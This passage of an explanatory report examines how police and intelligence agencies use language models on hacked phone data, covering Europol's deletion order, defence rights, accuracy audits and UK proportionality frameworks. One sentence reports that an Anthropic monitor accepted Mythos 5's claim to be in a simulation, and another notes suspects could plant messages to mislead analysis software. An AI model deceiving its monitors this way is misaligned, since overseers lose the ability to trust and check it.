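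EU law requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, such as witnesses and associates. A suspect's piano teacher is technically a contact, but labeling her an "associate" would make her sound like part of a gang. Correctly sorting 400 people found on one phone takes time. Europol had far larger datasets and did not sort them within the time limits its watchdog wanted.

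### Europol's deletion order

National police forces send Europol large datasets to analyse. Under its rules at the time, Europol could not keep data for long on people with no established link to crime, so it had to work out who everyone in a dataset was. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began an inquiry in 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020 for continuing to store large volumes of unsorted data. The EDPS (2022) said, when it announced a formal order, that Europol had taken some measures but had not complied.

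The order, dated 3 January 2022, gave Europol six months to categorise the people in each new dataset. Until then, Europol could use the data only for that purpose, and it had to delete whatever it had not categorised by the deadline. It had 12 months for the data it already held. It also had to report on its progress every quarter (Riehle, 2022, *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*). Europol replied that its work, and the police investigations it supports, often take longer than six months.

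On 28 June 2022, before the 12 months had passed, an amended Europol Regulation came into force. The EDPS (2022) described it as a structural change to how Europol handles uncategorised data. Two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had sent it before the new law, according to Wahl's *General Court* (2023).

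The watchdog went to court that September to have the two provisions annulled. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, it argued that they undermined legal certainty for people whose data was affected and threatened its own independence. The EU's General Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding whether the provisions were lawful. The court found that they did not directly concern the watchdog, partly because they left Europol some discretion, as a CJEU (2023) press release explains.

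In May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, concluded that the watchdog had the right to sue. The opinion is not binding (Riehle, 2025, *AG*), and the appeal was still pending at the end of 2025.

There is a reasonable case for changing the six-month rule, because murder and trafficking investigations can last for years and a dataset of millions of messages doesn't identify each person's role. Legislators also made the change openly. The retroactive part is much harder to defend. Europol had collected more data than it could lawfully keep, and its regulator had ordered it to work through the backlog or delete it. The law then allowed member states to let Europol continue. An agency that expects this to happen again has less reason to obey the next order.

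In 2025 Europol asked the EDPS about using existing machine-learning models to help with the backlog by categorising uncategorised data. The EDPS confirmed that the special regime from 2022 applies. Accurate software could help the piano teacher, because Europol would find out sooner that it had no reason to keep her data, but software that wrongly labelled her an associate could keep her in a police database for much longer. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that the EDPS called in August for robust safeguards and real oversight in a new proposal to expand the agency's powers.

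### The defence's right to test the evidence

If the detectives charge the suspect, his lawyer will want to know how 100,000 messages became the 200 in the prosecution's file. Dutch courts have dealt with a simpler version of this question. In a case against Naoufal F., police had used Hansken to search 3.6 million encrypted messages. The messages came from the Canadian servers of Ennetcom, an encrypted phone company, rather than from a hacked or seized phone.

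His lawyer, Inez Weski, asked how the data had got into Hansken and whether anyone had edited it. Investigators had already used the system in more than 500 cases, but nobody had asked such detailed questions before. The court accepted how police had obtained and searched the messages, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Hansken withstands judicial review* (2018).

Investigators had run several rounds of automated searches, with some human adjustment in between. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the searches might have favoured incriminating messages. They might also have left out a later message, such as "Only kidding", that could completely change the meaning of the one before it.

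The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that Dutch courts now treat Hansken's output as reliable and do not require an expert to examine it. That may be reasonable for a search index, since anyone can run the same search again and check the result against the original phone. Extending the same trust to a language model's choice of 200 messages would be a mistake, because the model may answer the same question differently the next day, and its maker may have withdrawn the version the police used.

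A defence lawyer needs the full set of messages, every question the detectives asked the model, the answers they rejected, and access to the same version of the model. Dutch lawyers can search EncroChat data from their own offices, which is a good start because they can look for messages the police missed. AI analysis may help the defence more than the police, since a lawyer working alone could never have read 100,000 messages.

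Landeck supports the suspect's right to know about the search, but not a right to know the model's settings. Once telling him would no longer endanger the investigation, the authorities must explain the grounds on which a court or independent body authorised access. This matters more for a hacked phone, because the owner may not know that anything happened. The ruling does not discuss how police should inform his 400 contacts.

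Austrian legislators also had to respond to a ruling from the country's Constitutional Court. The court said any analysis of data from a seized phone should be comprehensible, limited to what the investigation needs, and independently supervised, according to PYMNTS's *Seizure and Examination of Mobile Data and Data Carriers in Austria*. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that an analysis is not comprehensible if the police have not kept the questions used to produce it.

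### How a model could protect privacy

Posner's point that software can spare people from having humans read their data also applies to the piano teacher, as long as detectives receive only the 200 relevant messages and cannot open the rest whenever they like.

A model can also apply the same filter to the last message as to the first, while an officer in the seventh week of reading may get careless. Software can record every question detectives ask and every message it shows them, whereas an inspector cannot get a comparable record of what an officer noticed while scrolling through a phone.

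Privacy law can delay tools that would help in this way. Europol consulted the EDPS about software that finds faces in images and videos and blurs those of children, but paused the consultation because of unresolved legal questions about training models on publicly available data. CETaS suggests that agencies consider systems that intrude more in the short run but less in the long run, provided there is a way to measure the expected reduction.

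But applying the same filter everywhere can repeat one mistake across many phones. A filter that fails to recognise legal advice in Albanian will miss it on every phone whose owner writes to a lawyer in Albanian, whereas different officers would make different mistakes.

Analysis software does not always log who uses the data. In May 2026, CORRECTIV and its media partners reported in *They protect the law while breaking it* that Europol had run secret analysis platforms outside its official systems. Former officials cited in Agence Europe's *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws* said that one of these platforms, the Computer Forensic Network, held about 2,000 terabytes by 2019, including data on people not suspected of a crime. The network did not track who opened or changed the data, according to Biometric Update's *Europol operated ‘shadow’ IT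 systems without data safeguards*.

The investigation has already led to a complaint involving spyware, which somebody used to target a man named Yambio after he criticised Italian and EU cooperation with the Libyan coast guard. According to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data*, he believes that if any member state sent data from his phone to Europol, it would have gone through this network. That is still a suspicion, and missing access records would make it hard to find out who looked at his data.

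### What accuracy and audits would have to show

Recent error figures from other tasks are a warning for the AI analysis of hacked data. The German federal agency that receives reports of suspected child abuse images from an American clearinghouse told Computer Weekly that 48.3 per cent of the 205,728 reports it received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. The figure shows how many useless leads police can get when companies pass on reports in bulk, though it is not an error rate for an AI model.

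Error rates in face recognition depend heavily on test conditions. In October 2024, Europol signed a contract for software from the Japanese company NEC. American government tests had found that an NEC algorithm made identification errors up to 38 per cent of the time with badly lit photos. NEC replied that a British laboratory had found no false identifications in typical live use. Both results could be accurate because the tests differed, so detectives with a dark photograph from a suspect's phone need the error rate for badly lit photos.

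Language models can also treat claims in the text they analyze as true, as an Anthropic monitor did with Mythos 5's claim to be working in a simulation. A suspect who knows that software will analyze his phone could try to mislead it by filling the phone with messages about an innocent business.

An agency should therefore test a model on the kind of data it will analyse, including slang, jokes and several languages. It should report separately how often the model misses evidence, lets privileged messages through and draws false conclusions about contacts. A model could be 99 per cent accurate overall and still fail on all of the lawyer's messages, which make up only half a per cent of the phone's contents.

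The agency also has to check the messages the model rejected. If an inspector reads 300 of the 99,800 rejected messages, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that the model missed no more than about 1,000 relevant messages, or 1 per cent of those it rejected. If a random sample of 3,000 also contains nothing relevant, that limit falls to about 100. Reading 3,000 messages at ten seconds each would take just over eight hours. An inspector would also read 3,000 private messages that no one would otherwise have seen, so inspectors should take large samples from some phones rather than from every phone.

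Europol's first attempt fell well short of this. When staff from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) inspected the EncroChat models in September 2021, they found almost no documents from the development period about monitoring the training. Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical error. It had also argued that the models did not need prior review, which the EDPS (2022) says applies to new kinds of processing, but the EDPS started the review anyway.

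Supervision has since become more regular. In July 2025 inspectors examined Europol's face recognition for false matches, bias and accuracy, according to the EDPS's *Executive Summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026). The EDPS had asked for a six-month pilot of the NEC software to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol also has an internal fundamental rights officer, whose reports are not binding. The officer admits in many of them that no tools exist for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights.

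The watchdog has few staff for this work. Its AI unit had two people in 2024, and its 2025 budget covered two permanent posts and five contract staff. The watchdog told the European Parliament that this was still not enough, particularly for supervising AI in border control, migration, justice and law enforcement.

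## Frameworks for judging the intrusion of automated analysis

Automated analysis can be accurate and still intrude too far, since a summary of a phone's contents can reveal its owner's illness or his sister's divorce. British researchers and advisers have tried to list the questions a decision-maker should ask before an agency uses automated analysis on people's data.

A small group of people has done most of this work. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, wrote the 2023 CETaS report on automated analysis with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald. Calder also chairs the Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. John Davies, another panel member, helped David Anderson with the 2023 review of the Investigatory Powers Act. Because their contributors are connected, the report and the review do not independently confirm each other where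 they agree.

### What practitioners told the researchers

The CETaS team reviewed the law and the academic literature, then held interviews and focus groups with 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023. The participants were from government agencies and law enforcement, and some were lawyers outside government. CETaS also gave them three invented cases and asked them to decide, as an official would, whether an analysis was necessary and proportionate. CETaS acknowledges that the sample was small and included few people without practical experience, so the findings mainly show how insiders reason.

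The participants disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it mattered that software can select messages before any human is aware of them. A law enforcement lawyer started from a stricter rule, that an agency should not let a computer do anything it would not let a person do. Only a search that passed this test might be less intrusive when done by a computer. The stricter rule is useful for judging the use of language models. No commissioner would let an officer write a page about every contact in a suspect's phone, and the low cost of using a model does not make the practice more acceptable.

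They were also wary of scoring intrusion with numbers. Some feared that a formula would create false confidence in difficult cases, though one thought percentages might help when explaining an application to a Judicial Commissioner. Another noted that techniques used together can reveal more than their separate scores would suggest. Calder had once hoped to measure intrusion scientifically, and the panel held a workshop in Cambridge on the idea. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that by 2025 she doubted anyone would ever manage it.

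Interviewees rarely or never raised how intrusion grows with the number of people affected. This is surprising because AI changes the scale of surveillance more than any other aspect of it. ChatGPT was released only halfway through the interviews, which may partly explain the omission.

The resulting framework has six groups of questions:

| Factor | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Could the agency use less data? |
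| Results | Could the results lead it to collect more data? |
| Human inspection | Does it have enough staff to check what the software produces? |
| Tool design | Does the tool automate an existing task or create a new ability? |
| Data management | Who can open the data, and when must they delete it? |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and how serious is the threat? |

CETaS wants agencies to use the answers to identify risky proposals and examine those more closely, not to treat them as a verdict. It also repeats a warning from the tribunal that ruled on MI5's data failures: an agency cannot excuse unlawful conduct by recording it as a "high legal risk".

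The main weakness is that the agency answers the questions about its own plan. CETaS cites a warning by legal scholars Fiona de Londras and Jasmin Tregidga that officials may shape an advance assessment to support what they already believe. An outside reader who can challenge the answers would reduce that risk.

### The panel's questions, stage by stage

The Technology Advisory Panel's early guidance covered data collection and analysis in general. Its *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) distinguishes between people inspecting a whole dataset, a machine inspecting it, and a machine selecting a smaller set for people to read. The panel's *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022), published the same day, allow decision-makers to depart from the advice, describing it as "guidelines not tramlines".

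In April 2025, the Technology Advisory Panel adapted the CETaS questions to AI models in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, which follows a model through four stages.

At the concept stage, the agency has to explain why it needs AI when simpler software might do the job. It also considers what happens when the model misses something or raises a false alarm.

Development covers training and testing. The agency checks whether the training data resemble the data the model will later analyse, and whether it could use less data. If the agency adapts a company's model with its own data, it should ask whether any of that data could leak to the company.

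When the model is in use, the questions become more practical, such as whether officers can understand the results and act on them, and whether the agency could produce results in stages and stop when it has enough.

The last stage, exploitation, covers what happens to the results. The panel asks who receives them and whether those people understand the model's limits. It also asks about "model chains", in which one model's output goes into another model or a database without a person checking it. A false claim in a summary could then enter the next system as fact.

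The aid is non-binding advice, and is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy. IPCO (2025) said when announcing it that the panel makes no decisions and cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner. Commissioners do not have to consult the panel, and Computer Weekly understood that Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, had not consulted it before approving the secret government notice to Apple in January 2025.

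There is little public evidence that anyone uses the aid. IPCO's annual report for 2024 describes a different document, the "Scope of Interest in AI", which the panel helped draft, as the framework that informs inspections. This document covers AI that agencies use to prepare warrant applications, analyse the data they obtain, or decide what to keep and delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. IPCO (2025) said its main interests were whether AI lets agencies investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on each. The document therefore helps inspectors find AI systems but does not replace the panel's questions about whether using them is proportionate.

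Panel members may ask some of those questions in person. In 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ, the Metropolitan Police and three other bodies. But IPCO contracts the six members for only 20 days a year each, 120 in total, and it carried out 393 inspections in 2024.

### Summaries of 50 hacked phones

Suppose an intelligence service has lawfully hacked the phones of 50 suspected members of a people-smuggling network and wants a language model to summarise every message on them. This is realistic, since Privacy International thinks British agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, although its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* describes intelligence agencies' use of advanced processing as almost entirely secret.

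Based on the earlier figures for a single phone, the model would process five million messages for about $1,000. An officer would need about eight years of full-time work to read them. The phones could hold details of up to 20,000 contacts, although some contacts would appear on several phones.

| Question | What the service can establish | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Could it use less data? | Yes, by removing messages outside the warrant's dates and starting with five phones | How many leads it can afford to miss |
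| Would simpler software do? | It can run a keyword search on the five phones and compare the results | How much better the model must be to justify reading everything |
| Can staff check the summaries? | Yes, in about 167 hours | Whether that check is enough |
| Can it stop partway? | Yes, after each batch of phones | What should make it stop |
| Where will the results go? | It can list every person and system that receives them | Whether each one needs them |
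| How many people are affected? | Up to 20,000 contacts | Whether many small intrusions add up to a large one |

The estimate for checking assumes that each summary makes 200 factual claims and that an officer takes a minute to check each claim against the original messages. That workload is manageable, but the checks would catch only false claims. To find omissions, officers would have to read some of the messages the summary did not use. The panel wants human inspection to be both feasible and minimal, and these aims conflict here. A sensible compromise is to check every claim the service plans to act on and a small sample of the rest.

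Answering even the factual questions honestly improves the plan, because the service would then probably start with five phones, compare the model with a keyword search, and keep the summaries out of other databases until somebody has checked them.

Both frameworks also prompt the service to look for sensitive data. Under the earlier assumptions about filters for legal advice, the model would still read 1,250 privileged messages. An agency that wants to keep such material for use must tell IPCO, and a commissioner decides whether it may. Commissioners approved 141 of 144 such requests in 2024. But if the model paraphrases a lawyer's advice without identifying its source, officers may not realise that they need approval.

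A harder legal question is whether the number of contacts makes the intrusion more serious. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case Ed Bridges brought over live facial recognition. It did so on other grounds, but held that a negligible impact on one passer-by does not gain weight because many others experience it too, since this was "not a question of simple multiplication". On that reasoning, the service could argue that its 20,000 contacts hardly matter.

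The argument is weak if the summaries describe those contacts. Bridges's case concerned brief face scans that were deleted automatically when there was no match. A stored paragraph about a piano teacher's income is a real intrusion on her even if nobody else is affected. Critics of the ruling also argue that it overlooks the effect of surveilling large groups. Parliament recognised that effect in the Investigatory Powers Act, which treats bulk personal datasets as a special concern because most people in them are of no interest to the agencies.

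Urgency could reverse the decision even if every other answer stayed the same. If the network is moving 30 people in a sealed lorry tonight, summarising all 50 phones at once is easy to justify, even with a high risk of error. If the service is building a case over six months, it has time to start with five phones. Under the frameworks, a person makes that choice, and two commissioners could agree on every fact but reach different decisions. CETaS cites a study in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to influence what they considered proportionate.

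### Permission to analyse

For a targeted hack, one warrant normally covers both taking the messages and examining them. Several critics want more control over the examination. According to Anderson's review, Liberty, a civil liberties group, had raised in an appeal whether agencies need independent approval before they examine bulk personal datasets. Privacy International asked for oversight bodies to assess how new systems would affect human rights before agencies deploy them, a proposal Anderson thought "unquestionably correct".

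Privacy International's check would decide whether the service may have a summarising tool at all, while a case-by-case check like the one Liberty sought for datasets would decide whether the service may use the tool on these 50 phones. Assessing the tool once takes less work than reviewing each use, but an acceptable tool can still do harm if it is used in the wrong case.

The objection about workload is serious. If every targeted hacking warrant needed a second approval for analysis, commissioners would receive about 3,000 more applications a year. With 13 commissioners each working 80 days a year, each would handle nearly ten applications per day worked, up from about seven. IPCO has already warned that further budget cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions on requests for communications data, which would delay police investigations.

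The service could avoid most of this extra work by stating in its original hacking application what it wants to ask the model, so that a commissioner could approve the hack and the questions together. It would need a second approval only to ask something substantially different, such as whether any of the contacts had evaded tax. In an emergency, officers could start the analysis and get approval within three working days, as they already can for an urgent hack.

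### Limits, logs and training data

A cap on the number of queries would go further than either framework. The panel comes closest to a cap when it asks whether an agency can halt a model to avoid producing unnecessary results. An inspector could easily check a cap, but it could encourage officers to ask broader questions, and a single request to list every crime mentioned on 50 phones intrudes more than 100 narrow questions about one lorry.

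It would make more sense to limit whom the model may write about. In the smuggling case, a commissioner could restrict the summaries to the suspects and anyone who helps arrange a journey. The service could miss leads as a result, because the organiser may be a cousin whose messages never mention a journey. If it had evidence pointing to the cousin, the service could apply to widen the limit.

Liberty also asked for agencies to have stronger duties to disclose relevant information to their overseers, and for IPCO to have stronger powers to audit them. For a language model, this should mean logging each question, each answer, the officer who asked and the version of the model. Keeping such a log costs much less than paying inspectors to read it, so Privacy International's call for enough money to audit every agency matters as much as the legal power to do so.

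A log covers only the copies of the data that the agency knows about. In October 2026 IPCO disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices. Martin reports that some may contain data from hacked devices, although IPCO did not allege that any had reached an adversary. If one of them held a copy of the data from the 50 phones, even a complete record of the model's use would not show who had read that copy.

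A complete ban on training models with hacked data would also go beyond what CETaS and the panel propose. Both consider the possibility that more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion later, for example if a better model lets an agency collect fewer messages. Some CETaS interviewees thought training was less intrusive than a live investigation because it draws no conclusion about a particular person. That is true during training, but the agency may have to keep the messages longer to retrain the model.

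CETaS suggests asking whether anonymised or artificial messages would work instead of real ones. A good rule would make those the default and require an agency to show, by testing both, that real messages produce a much better model. If an agency promises less intrusion in future, CETaS wants it to measure whether intrusion falls.

Officials worry most about missing a threat. Earlier CETaS research found that intelligence analysts regard this as the most serious error, and one law enforcement interviewee asked whether people feared intrusion more than "a child dying because we didn't exploit the technology". This concern is a strong argument for emergency exceptions. It is a much weaker argument against keeping logs, because logs do not stop anyone from searching. It is also a much weaker argument for summarising every phone in a routine case. False leads also take officers away from real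 suspects.

### Anderson's case for a new Act

In 2023, Anderson recommended only modest changes to the Investigatory Powers Act, but he expected that Britain would need to replace it completely. Because earlier surveillance laws had lasted about 15 years, he thought the government would have to start considering a replacement before the end of the decade to produce a law for the 2030s.

Anderson's main reason was that the Act's concepts come from an older communications system. The term "telecommunications operator", which once meant a phone company, can now include a car manufacturer or a hotel chain. Interception and hacking increasingly overlap, yet the law treats them differently. The Act also concentrates on how agencies acquire and keep bulk data, and he thought the focus might need to shift to how they analyse it with AI.

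He suggested that the law might have to address unfair or discriminatory models as well as privacy. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, could then share oversight of intelligence with IPCO. For the 50 phones, this would put an expert in biased models alongside the judges, who would otherwise mainly consider whether the intrusion was justified.

Anderson did not draft rules for any of this. He wanted engineers, activists, officials and young people to help design the new law, and he wanted the agencies to be more open about what they do. He also warned against rushing, which is good advice for a law that may last 15 years, but agencies are adopting the technology in the meantime.

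Pressure for earlier action has grown. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and urged the government to act immediately. In November, Privacy International argued that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in the control of AI, and that intelligence agencies can escape some safeguards in data protection, equality and human rights law. A week later, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended the existing powers at a London conference, according to EconoTimes.

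Commissioners can already request more information before deciding on a warrant, so they do not need a new Act to ask about analysis. Before the service hacks the 50 phones, a commissioner could ask what it plans to do with the messages and why it needs a summary of all of them.
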